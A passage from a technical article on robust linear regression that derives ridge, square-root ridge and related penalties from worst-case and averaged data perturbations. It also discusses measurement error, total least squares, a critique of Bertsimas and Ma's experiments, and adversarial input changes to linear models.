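The adversary reaches this bound by moving each sample by the corresponding row of the worst matrix in the ellipsoidal set of size ρ = √(nδ), so splitting samples cannot increase the error further. The fit is again square-root ridge. In the running example, ρ = 0.1 corresponds to δ = 0.0033, and the largest mean squared error is 4.08, a third of the 12.25 found earlier for the sum of squared errors.

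Other distances give other penalties. If the distance is the largest change in any one feature, ‖β‖₁ replaces ‖β‖₂ and the fit is the square-root lasso. If the distance also counts changes in the outcomes, weighted the same as changes in the features, ‖β‖₂ becomes √(1 + ‖β‖₂²), as in El Ghaoui and Lebret's version with errors in y.

The new description does help in choosing the size of the set. Blanchet and colleagues pick the smallest δ for which the set contains, with a chosen probability such as 95%, some distribution whose best coefficients are the true ones. With a fixed number of features, the radius √δ shrinks like 1/√n, whereas general bounds on how far a sample lies from its source distribution give a radius that shrinks like n^(−1/k). With ten features, halving the radius takes four times as much data under Blanchet and colleagues' rule and about a thousand times as much under the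 general bounds.

### Spreading samples without shifting them

Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Tikhonov Regularization is Optimal Transport Robust under Martingale Constraints*, add one condition to this problem. The adversary may still split each sample, but the parts must average out to the original position, so eᵢ has mean zero for every i. Probability theorists call a random sequence a martingale if the expected next value always equals the current one, hence the name of the constraint. The worst case becomes

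MSE + δ‖β‖₂²

Multiplying by n gives the ridge objective with λ = nδ. The proof takes one expansion. The mean squared error after the move is the average over the samples of

rᵢ² − 2rᵢ(mean of eᵢ)ᵀβ + mean of (eᵢᵀβ)²

The middle term is zero by the constraint. The last term averages to at most δ‖β‖₂², because (eᵢᵀβ)² ≤ ‖eᵢ‖₂²‖β‖₂² and the squared movements average at most δ. The adversary reaches this bound by sending half of each sample a distance √δ along β and the other half the same distance the opposite way. (The worst perturbation that Li and colleagues print needs dividing by ‖β‖₂, or it exceeds the budget whenever ‖β‖₂ is above 1.)

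With the same total budget as the ellipsoidal set, nδ = ρ², the penalty strength is λ = ρ². The square-root ridge objective, once squared, contains this same ridge objective plus the cross term 2ρ‖r‖₂‖β‖₂, and the mean constraint removes exactly that cross term. In the running example:

| Errors with a total budget of ρ = 0.1 | Squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Average over the ellipsoidal set | 9.09 |
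| Worst case, each sample keeps its mean | 9.25 |
| Worst case, each mean may shift by up to 0.02 | 10.25 |
| Worst case, no constraint on the means | 12.25 |

Averaging cancels the part of the squared error that is linear in the perturbation, and the mean constraint prevents the adversary from using that part. In both cases, the perturbation adds βᵀCβ to the squared error, where C is the total covariance of the errors. A uniform draw from the ellipsoidal set spreads the errors evenly over all k directions, which gives λ of about ρ²/k. The adversary puts all the errors along β, the only direction that affects the predictions, which gives λ = ρ².

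Bertsimas and Ma restate the theorem of Li and colleagues and describe their own averaging as a deterministic alternative to it. The theorem gives an exact regularisation strength that is simpler than any of Bertsimas and Ma's, although their introduction says that exact strengths were not available from such related settings.

### What the adversary can do under the constraint

Mean-preserving moves spread a distribution out, so every convex function has at least as high an average under the new distribution as under the original. The adversary can therefore add variance to the features but can't remove any. In expectation, XᵀX becomes XᵀX + C, while Xᵀy stays the same.

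A large enough budget makes the unconstrained worst-case fit exactly zero. It does not do this to the ridge fit, because under the constraint the adversary can only add noise to a feature, not cancel its relation to the outcome.

The constrained worst case also covers some errors for which the averaging result fails, such as errors that are correlated between features. The adversary may choose any C whose diagonal entries add up to at most λ, so the ridge objective is an upper bound on the expected squared error for every such C. For example, the two temperature features that shared one faulty thermometer had errors of up to 0.1 in three samples. The variances of these errors add up to 0.02, so with λ = 0.02 the bound on the increase in expected squared error is 0.5 at β = (3, 4), and the actual increase is 0.49. At β = (3, −4), the two errors nearly cancel and the actual increase is only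 0.01, but the bound is still 0.5.

The guarantee is fragile if the means are even slightly off. Li and colleagues relax the constraint by letting the mean of each sample shift by up to a length ε. If ε² ≤ δ, the worst-case mean squared error is

MSE + δ‖β‖₂² + 2ε‖β‖₂ × (mean absolute residual)

In the running example, a shift of 0.02 uses only 12% of the squared movement, but it adds 1 to the squared error, four times as much as the ridge penalty. The constraint has no effect when ε is large enough, and the problem then becomes square-root ridge again.

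### Is the constraint a plausible model of errors?

Li and colleagues motivate the constraint as a way to avoid overly conservative fits, not as a description of how real errors behave.

Real errors don't always satisfy the constraint, which requires the true value to equal the recorded one on average. An oven set to 200 degrees satisfies it if the actual temperature fluctuates around 200. An instrument that adds noise to the true value does not, because an unusually high reading is more likely to be an overestimate. For example, if true values follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and the instrument adds normal noise with variance 0.25, a reading 2 units above average corresponds, on average, to a true value only 1.6 units above average. Statisticians call the oven's kind of error Berkson error and the instrument's kind classical error. Incorrect vital readings are closer to classical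 error. The averaged fit has the same limitation, since it draws Δ without regard to X.

The constraint also rules out the errors of a thermometer that always reads too low, and errors that depend on the outcome, as when patients with high blood pressure understate how much salt they eat. The constraint is more natural for future inputs that consist of values like the recorded ones plus new noise.

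### Ridge from a fixed table of errors

Bertsimas and Copenhaver concede in a footnote that their problems are only equivalent to ridge regression. They add that one can use the squared loss directly with more complicated uncertainty sets, but they don't construct such a set. No set chosen without looking at the data gives exactly the ridge objective for every y. If the set contains a Δ with Δβ ≠ 0 for some β, then Δ can raise the squared error at that β by any amount, because some outcomes y make r long and opposite to Δβ, whereas the ridge penalty at that β is the same for every y.

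An uncertainty set that depends on the data can give exactly the ridge objective. Suppose n is at least k + 2, and let the set contain every matrix Δ whose columns are orthogonal to y and to every column of X, and whose entries have a root sum of squares of at most ρ. Then Δβ is orthogonal to r for every β, so the cross term is zero and the largest squared error is exactly ‖r‖₂² + ρ²‖β‖₂². Using this set assumes that the errors have no linear relation to y or to any column of X.

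### Extensions and limits

Without the mean constraint, the worst case depends on the order of the Wasserstein distance. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) covers every order p from 2 to infinity, where the transport cost is the p-th power of the distance moved. If sample i moves a distance tᵢ ≥ 0 and the radius is w, the worst case is the largest mean of (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖β‖₂)² for which the mean of tᵢ^p is at most w^p. Order 2 gives square-root ridge. Infinite order gives adversarial training, because every sample can move by at most w. Below order 2 the worst case is infinite, because moving a tiny share of the probability very far raises the squared error faster than the transport cost.

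With the mean constraint, every order p ≥ 2 gives the same ridge objective, with δ = w². The limit on the p-th powers of the movements implies that the mean squared movement is at most w², and moving every sample by ±w along β reaches that value.

The exact match depends on the squared loss and the linear model. For logistic regression, Li and colleagues prove only that the constrained worst case is at most the ordinary loss plus (δ/8)‖β‖₂². *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) shows that, without the mean constraint and for orders above 1, quantile regression (which predicts a median or another quantile) is essentially the only convex model in a broad class whose worst case is the loss plus a norm penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) notes that the exact penalty does not generally hold for flexible, nonparametric models.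 Unlike a linear model, a curved model has a slope that varies from point to point, so its response to a given movement varies too.

*Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) derives ridge regression without any mean constraint by minimizing worst-case regret. The adversary may move features and outcomes freely within a Wasserstein radius √δ. A fit's regret is its mean squared error on the new distribution minus that of the best linear fit for that distribution. Least squares can have unlimited regret. For example, the adversary can shrink a feature almost to nothing in the observed data and make the outcomes slightly correlated with it, so that the feature's coefficient becomes huge.

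With one outcome, the recommended method is ridge regression with λ = nδ, the same value as under the mean constraint. Its regret is at most 36κδ, where κ is 1 + ‖β‖₂² plus the mean squared residual divided by the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, all evaluated at the least-squares fit. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor across all problems with a given κ. The constant 36 is large, though. In the earlier example with 1000 samples and ten coefficients of 1, κ is about 12, so the bound at δ = 0.01 is 4.3, more than four times the noise variance.

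This result doesn't single out ridge regression, because the usual worst-case fit achieves the same rate when there is one outcome. The two methods differ when there are many outcomes. In simulations with up to 200 features and 200 outcomes, the regret of the usual worst-case fit grew with the square root of the dimension, while the regret of Nietert and Kuhn's method stayed flat. But with several outcomes, their penalty is the squared largest singular value of the coefficient matrix, which is not the ridge penalty.

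## Does the averaged penalty improve predictions on noisy data?

The averaged penalty improves predictions if the inputs at prediction time are noisier than the training data. If both are equally noisy, ordinary least squares already allows for the noise. If only the training data are noisy, the least-squares coefficients are too small, and the penalty shrinks them further.

### Three places for the noise

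Suppose every feature value has independent additive noise with mean zero and variance σ². Averaging the squared error over this noise gives ridge regression with λ = nσ². Each of the four uncertainty sets corresponds to a value of σ², such as ρ²/3 for the box.

Suppose there is one feature with variance 1, a true coefficient of 1, input noise with variance σ² = 0.25, and enough samples that chance hardly affects the fit. If the model has coefficient b and the input is the true value x plus noise u, the prediction b(x + u) misses x by (1 − b)x − bu. The mean squared error is therefore (1 − b)² + 0.25b² on noisy inputs and (1 − b)² on clean ones. Noise in the outcome adds the same amount for every b, so the table omits it.

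| Coefficient | Which fit gives it | Error on noisy inputs | Error on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | least squares on clean data | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | ridge on clean data, or least squares on noisy data | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.667 | ridge on noisy data | 0.222 | 0.111 |

When the training data are clean and new inputs are noisy, ridge regression cuts the error from 0.25 to 0.20, and no other coefficient does better. Least squares divides the covariance between feature and outcome (1) by the variance of the feature (1), which gives a coefficient of 1. The ridge penalty adds 0.25 to the variance, which lowers the coefficient to 1/1.25 = 0.8. The averaged objective fits this situation exactly because it is the expected squared error on the same samples, with the same outcomes but fresh noise in the features.

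If the training data are as noisy as the new inputs, the recorded feature already has variance 1.25. Its covariance with the outcome is still 1, because the noise is unrelated to the outcome, so least squares gives a coefficient of 0.8 without a penalty. Ridge regression with λ = nσ² adds the noise variance a second time and gives 1/1.5, or 0.667, which raises the error from 0.20 to 0.222.

If the training data are noisy and the new inputs are clean, the best coefficient is 1. Least squares gives 0.8, with an error of 0.04. The penalty raises the error to 0.111. To get a coefficient of 1, the analyst has to subtract 0.25n from XᵀX.

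All three results follow from one formula. If the noise variance is τ² in the training features and σ² in the new inputs, the right adjustment is

λ = n(σ² − τ²)

For example, a clinical trial may record blood pressure as the average of six readings, while a doctor later takes only one. If a single reading has noise variance 0.24, the average has variance 0.04, and the penalty should be 0.20n, not 0.24n.

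### Least squares on noisy data is already ridge-like

Statisticians call the drop from 1 to 0.8 attenuation. In *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error*, a review of regression with mismeasured features, Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague (2026) show that noise with covariance Σ in each row raises the expected squared error by nβᵀΣβ. The same identity produces the averaged penalty. They treat the extra term as a bias to remove because they want the true coefficients, whereas Bertsimas and Ma add it on purpose, even though the squared error on their data may already include it.

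*Errors-in-variables Fréchet Regression with Low-rank Covariate Approximation* (2023) reports the same effect in simulations of a generalisation of regression that allows non-numerical outcomes. Measurement errors raised the smallest singular values of the feature matrix, which reduced the problems caused by nearly duplicate features and made the uncorrected estimator behave like ridge regression.

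With several features, noise in one of them changes all the coefficients. Suppose two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, only the first affects the outcome, with coefficient 1, and only the first has noise, with variance 0.25. Least squares then gives coefficients of 0.75 and 0.125. The second is positive because the second feature carries some information about the true value of the first. These coefficients are misleading about what causes the outcome, but they are the best available for predicting from equally noisy inputs. *Causal Dantzig* (2017), a paper on inferring causes from data, makes the same distinction and concludes that attenuation can be ignored when predicting from the noisy features themselves.

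The averaged penalty is also wrong for Berkson error, such as an oven's fluctuations around its set temperature. The outcome depends on the true temperature, so it changes with the error, but averaging over Δ keeps y fixed. If the settings have variance 1, the fluctuations have variance 0.25 and the true coefficient is 1, least squares on the settings gives 1. This is also the best coefficient for predicting from future settings, with a mean squared error of 0.25 from the unrecorded fluctuations. Ridge regression with λ = 0.25n gives a coefficient of 0.8 and a mean squared error of 0.29.

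### Evidence from clinical prediction models

The three noise placements occur in medicine. For example, researchers may weigh patients on a scale while a clinic uses self-reported weight. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated how such differences affect logistic regression, which predicts the probability of an event. One of their measures was the calibration slope, the slope from regressing the actual outcomes on the model's predicted log-odds. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average.

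In the one-feature linear example, least squares has a calibration slope of 0.8 if only the new inputs are noisy, 1 if both are noisy and 1.25 if only the training data are. A ridge penalty of λ = nσ² changes these slopes to 1, 1.2 and 1.5, so it corrects calibration only in the first case.

Luijken and colleagues found the same pattern without a penalty. They fitted models to 2,000 simulated patients, tested them on another 2,000, and repeated this 10,000 times for each of 432 combinations of settings. With one predictor and purely random noise, the calibration slope averaged about 0.38 when the measurements were noisier at testing than at fitting, 1.00 when they were equally noisy, and 3.1 when they were less noisy. The slopes are further from 1 than in the linear example because the noise was larger, with a standard deviation up to twice the predictor's.

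Cleaner inputs at testing still helped the models tell patients apart, raising the probability that a random patient with the event was ranked above a random patient without it from 0.66 to 0.75. But the predicted risks were too close to the average, and a ridge penalty would have moved them closer. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* extends the work to models that predict the time until an event and also finds a substantial effect. It recommends collecting training data with the procedures that the clinic will use, which would make the noise the same in training and in use and remove the need for a correction.

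### Subtracting from XᵀX

For noisy training data and clean new inputs, the corrected coefficients are

β = (XᵀX − nσ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The correction for measurement error is ridge regression with a negative penalty. *Non-separable covariance models for spatio-temporal data, with applications to neural encoding analysis* (2017) describes ridge regression as the opposite of this correction. The correction needs an estimate of σ², which Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague suggest getting from the spread of repeated measurements of some samples.

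Subtracting the noise variance can make the fit very unstable. Suppose two features with variance 1 have a correlation of 0.99, so the variance along the direction in which they differ is only 0.01. Noise with variance 0.25 raises it to 0.26. With 1,000 samples, the measured value has a standard error of about 0.012, so subtracting 0.25 leaves a negative value in roughly one dataset in five, and the corrected objective then has no minimum. More generally, *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) explains that a negative penalty gives a well-defined fit only if its magnitude is less than the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX (or of XXᵀ, if there are more features than samples).

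If there are more features than samples, XᵀX has zero eigenvalues, and subtracting a positive multiple of the identity makes them negative. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague describe two remedies. One replaces the corrected matrix with the nearest matrix that has no negative eigenvalues. The other adds a ridge penalty to the corrected problem, and under certain conditions some positive penalty lowers the coefficient error. An analyst may therefore subtract one multiple of the identity to remove bias and add another to reduce variance.

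### Total least squares

Total least squares also subtracts from XᵀX, but it estimates how much to subtract from the data. It looks for the smallest changes Δ to the features and δ to the outcomes that make the fit exact, so that y + δ = (X + Δ)β. For a given β, the smallest such changes have a root sum of squares of

‖r‖₂ / √(1 + ‖β‖₂²)

and the method picks the β that minimises this ratio. The worst-case fit with errors in both X and y instead minimises ‖r‖₂ + ρ√(1 + ‖β‖₂²). The same square root appears in both. Larger coefficients raise the worst-case penalty, but they lower the total least squares ratio because they let a small change in the features explain a large residual.

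Setting the gradient of the ratio to zero gives

β = (XᵀX − s²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where s is the smallest singular value of the matrix that joins y to X as an extra column. *Use of PSO in Parameter Estimation of Robot Dynamics; Part Two* (2012) states the solution in this form, and *Robust Least Squares for Quantized Data Matrices* (2020) points out that ridge regression adds to the diagonal of XᵀX where total least squares subtracts from it. In the earlier example with x = (1, 2, 2) and y = (1, 2, 3), s² is 0.22 and the coefficient rises from 1.222 to 1.253.

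Total least squares subtracts the right amount only if the outcome noise has the same variance as the noise in each feature. In the one-feature example with σ² = 0.25, it gives the true coefficient of 1 if the outcome noise has variance 0.25. If the outcome noise has variance 1, it attributes too much of the misfit to noise in the feature and gives 1.44. The error on clean inputs is then 0.20, five times that of uncorrected least squares.

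A more flexible version appears in *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017), which minimises

½‖y − (X + Δ)β‖₂² + η‖Δ‖₂²

over both β and Δ, where ‖Δ‖₂² is the sum of squared entries. Minimising over Δ first leaves a multiple of ‖r‖₂²/(2η + ‖β‖₂²). Setting 2η to the ratio of the outcome noise variance to the feature noise variance, which is 4 in the example with outcome noise of variance 1, gives the true coefficient again. This version needs the ratio of the two variances but not their sizes.

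Total least squares is unstable in the same way as other methods that subtract a ridge term. *Robust Least Squares for Quantized Data Matrices* describes a remedy by Golub, Hansen and O'Leary, who limited the length of β, which adds a positive ridge term to the negative one.

### Small samples

Ridge regression can still help when training data and new inputs are equally noisy, because it reduces the variance of the coefficients. Suppose there are ten uncorrelated features with variance 1, each with a true coefficient of 0.3, and the outcome noise has variance 1. Noise in the features has variance 0.25 in both the training data and the new inputs. The best coefficients for prediction are then 0.24. The table gives the expected error above that of these coefficients, assuming that the columns of the training data are exactly uncorrelated.

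| Fit | 50 samples | 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.236 | 0.0024 |
| Ridge, λ = nσ² | 0.184 | 0.0216 |
| Ridge, λ = 20.5 | 0.178 | 0.0024 |

With 50 samples, λ = nσ² = 12.5 happens to be near the best value of 20.5 and cuts the excess error by about a fifth. The best value depends on the unexplained variance in the outcome and the size of the coefficients, and it stays at 20.5 as the sample grows. But nσ² grows to 1,250 with 5,000 samples, which makes the excess error nine times that of least squares. In this example, the averaged penalty improves predictions up to about 180 samples and worsens them beyond that.

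The best ridge penalty for a small sample can be negative. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, study a problem with one informative coordinate of variance γ and d nuisance coordinates of variance 1. Their simplest case has a single training sample with outcome 1, so the coefficient vector of every ridge fit is a multiple of that sample. With γ = 100 and d = 2,000, the fit without a penalty has an error of 0.91 on new samples, barely better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The best multiple has an error of 0.17. It corresponds to λ = −1,980 and predicts 17.5 for the training sample. A negative penalty helps because the nuisance coordinates add 2,000 to the sample's squared length, which shrinks the fit as much as a penalty of 2,000 would, and the noise in new samples justifies far less shrinkage.

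### Choosing λ by formula or by cross-validation

Cross-validation scores each λ on held-out rows of the training table, which contain the same kind of noise as the rows used for fitting, so it favors the λ that predicts best on equally noisy inputs. Unlike the formula λ = nσ², it needs no estimate of σ² and accounts for noise in the outcomes.

If the new inputs will be cleaner or noisier than the training data, cross-validation estimates the wrong prediction error. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague call the criterion biased when the features contain errors and the goal is to recover the true relationship. Adding m(σ² − τ²)‖β‖₂² to the squared error on a held-out fold of m rows corrects for the difference in noise. In the one-feature example with noisy training data, cross-validation would give the coefficients 1, 0.8 and 0.667 scores of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.222 per row. For clean new inputs, the correction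 subtracts 0.25, 0.16 and 0.111, which leaves 0, 0.04 and 0.111, the errors on clean inputs in the table above.

The formula has a clear advantage when the training data are clean and the new inputs will be noisy. Ordinary cross-validation would choose a λ close to zero, giving an error of 0.25 on noisy inputs, compared with 0.20 for λ = nσ². But the analyst must know both how large the noise is and where it occurs.

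### Bertsimas and Ma's experiments

Bertsimas and Ma compared the averaged fit with the worst-case fit on ten public datasets from the UCI machine learning repository. The datasets, which include wine quality, car fuel consumption and the strength of concrete, have between 193 and 4,898 samples and between 5 and 34 features. They rescaled each variable by its minimum and maximum. They drew perturbations from each of the four sets at six sizes, with ρ between 0.001 and 0.3, and repeated each draw ten times, for 2,400 runs. In each run they used 80% of the samples for fitting and the rest for testing.

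They report that the averaged fit's mean squared error on the test samples was on average 0.4% to 0.9% lower than the worst-case fit's, and that this gain grew with the size of the noise except for the box, where it shrank. They also report that λ from their formulas gave errors 0.6% to 0.8% lower than λ from cross-validation.

A second group of experiments used synthetic data with 300 to 900 samples and 3 to 10 informative features. The averaged fit was better for all four uncertainty sets, but its advantage shrank as the number of samples or informative features grew.

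The experiments give little evidence that the averaged penalty protects predictions against noise. It may plausibly predict better than the worst-case fit, since *Robust Least Squares Methods Under Bounded Data Uncertainties* (2013) had already described worst-case fits as usually unsatisfactory on average because they are so conservative.

On the UCI data, Bertsimas and Ma added the perturbations before splitting the data into training and test samples, so both contained the same kind of noise. Least squares already targets the best coefficients for such data, so a penalty can help only by reducing variance. Testing whether the penalty protects against perturbations would require adding them to the test samples alone. The reported comparison covers only the two robust methods, and ordinary least squares would be a useful baseline.

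### How much noise the four sets contained

For three of the uncertainty sets, the noise was also very small. The table shows the noise and the penalty for the red wine dataset, which has 1,599 samples and 12 features, at the largest size, ρ = 0.3, using the corrected constants and all the samples.

| Set | Typical error in one entry | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.17 | 48 |
| Ellipsoidal | 0.002 | 0.0075 |
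| Diamond | 0.00002 | 0.0000008 |
| Budget, Γ = 0.24 | 0.00002 | 0.0000008 |

After rescaling, the features range from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.00002 is far below the precision of almost any measurement. The corresponding averaged fit is practically the same as least squares. Any gain for the diamond and budget sets must therefore come from something other than protection against noise.

The gain from using the formula instead of cross-validation supports the same conclusion. For the ellipsoidal, diamond and budget sets, Bertsimas and Ma found that the gain was about the same at all noise levels, although ρ varied by a factor of 300. For the diamond and budget sets, a fit with almost no penalty predicted slightly better than one with a cross-validated penalty.

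The box noise is large enough to affect the fit, and the penalty counts it twice. Suppose a rescaled feature has a standard deviation of 0.2 (variance 0.04) and a true coefficient of 1. The noise variance at ρ = 0.3 is 0.03, so least squares estimates the coefficient as 0.04/0.07 = 0.57 and the averaged fit estimates it as 0.04/0.10 = 0.4. Ignoring noise in the outcome, the error on equally noisy inputs is 0.0171 for least squares and 0.0192 for the averaged fit, about 12% higher. This would explain why the gain shrank as the box noise grew. Bertsimas and Ma attribute the exception to over-protection, because λ for the box grows with the number of samples and over-regularises the fit. Their explanation is consistent with double counting, but it does not explain why a penalty matched to the true noise would be too strong.

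### Two scales for one λ

The experiments used ‖y − Xβ‖₂ + λ‖β‖₂ as the worst-case objective for all four sets, but it is the worst case only for the ellipsoidal set. The box, diamond and budget runs therefore did not compare the averaged fit with the worst-case fit for the same set.

Every solution of this worst-case objective is also a ridge fit or one of its limits, so the two methods can differ only in how strongly they shrink the coefficients. Bertsimas and Ma cross-validated both over the same values of λ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. But the same λ shrinks the coefficients by different amounts in the two objectives, because a worst-case λ corresponds to a ridge penalty of λ‖r‖₂/‖β‖₂. With 1,000 samples, a typical residual of 0.1 and coefficients of length 1, the ratio ‖r‖₂/‖β‖₂ is about 3.2. The grid then covers ridge penalties from 0 to 1 for the averaged fit and from 0 to 3.2 for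 the worst-case fit, with gaps about three times as wide. A difference of less than 1% in test error could easily come from this mismatch.

The grid also limits cross-validation to λ values of at most 1, well below the box penalties. For the red wine data at ρ = 0.3, the formula gives 48. The comparison between the formula and cross-validation on the box therefore reflects the limits of the grid as well as the choice of method.

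Bertsimas and Ma also object that cross-validation chose different values of λ for different noise draws on the same dataset. For the box, it chose the same λ in all ten draws in only 23% of the combinations of dataset and noise size, and as many as six different values in 5% of them. It always chose a single value for the diamond and budget sets, which they attribute to noise so small that the ten noisy copies are almost identical. But the ten box copies really are different datasets, so their best penalties may differ. A varying λ also does not necessarily harm predictions, since the error barely changes near the best penalty.

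The 2,400 runs are also far from independent, because they all use the same ten datasets. For the diamond and budget sets, the 60 noisy versions of each dataset are nearly identical.

The shared solution path would produce the shrinking advantage seen in the synthetic data. With a fixed λ, the ridge shrinkage falls roughly like 1/n, while the worst-case shrinkage falls like 1/√n because ‖r‖₂ grows with the square root of the sample size. Both fits approach least squares as samples are added, so the difference between them disappears. More informative features tend to make ‖β‖₂ larger, which lowers the ridge penalty that corresponds to a given worst-case λ and also brings the two fits closer together.

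## Does a ridge fit resist inputs or training data chosen by an attacker?

A ridge fit resists an attacker who can move an input only a limited Euclidean distance. If the features are normally distributed, the best linear defence against that attack is a ridge fit. A ridge fit protects much less against small changes to many features at once, and hardly at all against a grossly wrong outcome in the training data.

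### The largest error on one input

Suppose the model is already fitted, and an attacker can change a new input x to x + δ before the model predicts its outcome y. This is a test-time perturbation. The error goes from e = y − xᵀβ to e − δᵀβ. If some norm of δ is at most ε, then δᵀβ can take any value between −ε‖β‖\* and ε‖β‖\*, where ‖β‖\* is the dual norm. The attacker picks the sign that makes things worse, so the largest absolute error is

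|y − xᵀβ| + ε‖β‖\*

If β = (3, 4), ε = 0.1 and the error before the attack is 1, an attacker can raise the error to 1.7 by changing each feature by 0.1, to 1.5 with a change of Euclidean length 0.1, and to 1.4 with changes whose absolute values add up to 0.1. The attacker has to know β and whether the prediction is too high or too low, since a change in the wrong direction reduces the error.

Now average over many inputs. Write a² for the mean squared error without an attack and b for ε‖β‖\*. The mean squared error under attack is a² + b² plus 2b times the mean absolute error. The mean absolute error is at most a, so Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, conclude that the result always lies between a² + b² and twice that. For normally distributed errors, the mean absolute error is √(2/π)a, or about 0.8a, and the mean squared error under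 attack is

a² + 1.6ab + b²

Robustness therefore depends only on the ordinary error and the dual norm of the coefficients. Shrinking the coefficients lowers the norm but usually raises the error.

### What the ridge penalty guarantees

For each singular value d of X, ridge regression multiplies the matching component of y by d/(d² + λ). This factor is largest at d = √λ, where it equals 1/(2√λ). Hence

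‖β‖₂ ≤ ‖y‖₂/(2√λ)

and a change of length ε to an input moves the prediction by at most ε‖y‖₂/(2√λ). The bound needs no assumptions about the data.

In the earlier example with 1000 samples, ten coefficients of 1 and noise of variance 1, ‖y‖₂ is about 105. With λ = 1000, the bound on ‖β‖₂ is 1.66 and the actual value is 1.58. With λ = 3.3, the averaged penalty for the box, the bound is 29 and the actual value is 3.15. The bound is nearly exact only if the singular values are close to √λ.

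A large penalty increases the error when the attack is weak. Setting λ = 1000 halves all the coefficients and raises the mean squared error without an attack from 1 to 3.5. Under attacks of length 0.1, the error is 4.0, compared with 1.6 for least squares. This penalty helps only against stronger attacks, such as those of length 1, where ridge regression has an error of about 10.7 and least squares has 16.

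### The best defence against changes of limited length

Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, work out the best linear model for normally distributed features with covariance matrix Σ and true coefficients β₀. They measure the error against the noise-free outcome. Under attacks of length ε, the model with the smallest mean squared error is

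β = (Σ + μI)⁻¹Σβ₀

which is what ridge regression with λ = nμ gives when the sample is very large. The best μ is zero for weak attacks, and for strong enough attacks the best model has all its coefficients at zero.

If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the two thresholds are ε = 0.80 and ε = 1.25. At ε = 1 the best model halves every coefficient of β₀. This lowers the error under attack from ‖β₀‖₂² to 0.90‖β₀‖₂², but raises the error without an attack from zero to 0.25‖β₀‖₂². Setting all the coefficients to zero also gives an error under attack of ‖β₀‖₂². For these features, the best model at any ε reduces the error under attack by at most about 10% compared with the better of keeping β₀ and setting all the coefficients to zero.

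Ridge regression helps much more when the features have unequal variances, for example when the variances are 1 and 0.01, the true coefficients are (1, 3), and the attacker can make changes of length 0.3.

| Model | Coefficients | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| True coefficients | (1, 3) | 0 | 0.90 |
| All zero | (0, 0) | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Best multiple of the true coefficients | (0.73, 2.20) | 0.08 | 0.87 |
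| Ridge, λ = 0.1n | (0.91, 0.27) | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The second feature hardly varies, so it contributes little to the predictions, but its large coefficient lets an attacker change a prediction a lot by changing that feature a little. Ridge regression shrinks coefficients most in the low-variance direction, which is the right response here.

Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, prove that scaling the true coefficients uniformly can be arbitrarily worse than the best defence when there are many features with steadily declining variances. They also study gradient descent, which starts with all coefficients at zero and improves them in small steps. With unlimited data, running it to the end gives the true coefficients, which can be a very poor defence, but stopping it at the right moment gives an error under attack at most 1.69 times the smallest possible. The proof compares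 gradient descent stopped at time t with a ridge fit whose penalty is proportional to 1/t.

The right penalty depends on ε, Σ and β₀. Since Σ and β₀ are unknown, Xing and colleagues estimate them by standard methods and then solve for μ. According to *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025), such a ridge estimator reaches the minimax rate, meaning that no method's error falls faster with the sample size on the hardest problems. Even with noise-free outcomes, a finite sample does not determine the robust coefficients exactly, because they depend on Σ. Inputs without outcomes help to estimate Σ, so they improve the defence.

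If the error includes outcome noise, some shrinkage is best for every ε above zero. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani derive the best trade-off between the error with and without an attack, for uncorrelated features with variance 1, in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020). Every point on their curve is a scaled-down copy of β₀, so with unlimited data every point is a ridge fit. In their example, signal and noise both have variance 1 and ε is 0.5. (They divide all squared errors and squared coefficients by the number of features.) By their formulas, the true coefficients have an error of 1 without an attack and 2.05 under attack. The best defence roughly halves the coefficients, which raises the error without an attack to 1.24 and lowers the error under attack to 1.76.

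### Small changes to many features

Suppose a model has 10,000 coefficients, all equal to 0.01, so that ‖β‖₂ = 1. Changing the input by a vector of Euclidean length 0.01 moves the prediction by at most 0.01. But an attacker who raises every feature by 0.01 moves it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the features have variance 1, each one changes by only 1% of a standard deviation, which would be hard to notice.

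The ridge guarantee bounds ‖β‖₂, but changes of up to ε in every feature can shift a prediction by as much as ε‖β‖₁. With k features, ‖β‖₁ can be √k times as large as ‖β‖₂, so the guarantee against such changes is √k times weaker.

Ribeiro and Schön give an example where these equal coefficients arise naturally. The outcome y has variance 1, and each of k features is y/√k plus independent noise with variance 1/k. Each feature alone predicts y poorly, but a model with all coefficients equal to 1/√k has a mean squared error of 1/k. With 10,000 features the error is 0.0001. An attack of Euclidean length 0.01 raises it to 0.0004. An attack that changes every feature by 0.01 raises it to about 1.02, which is worse than always predicting zero. Adding more features reduces the ordinary error but makes this second attack stronger.

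Every linear model fails on this example. The features are interchangeable, so the best linear defence also has equal coefficients, and its error is still 0.90. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that in other cases a good linear defence can exist even though no ridge penalty strength gives it. With uncorrelated features of equal variance and unlimited data, ridge fits are multiples of β₀, and under per-feature attacks the best multiple can be arbitrarily worse than the best linear model as the number of features grows.

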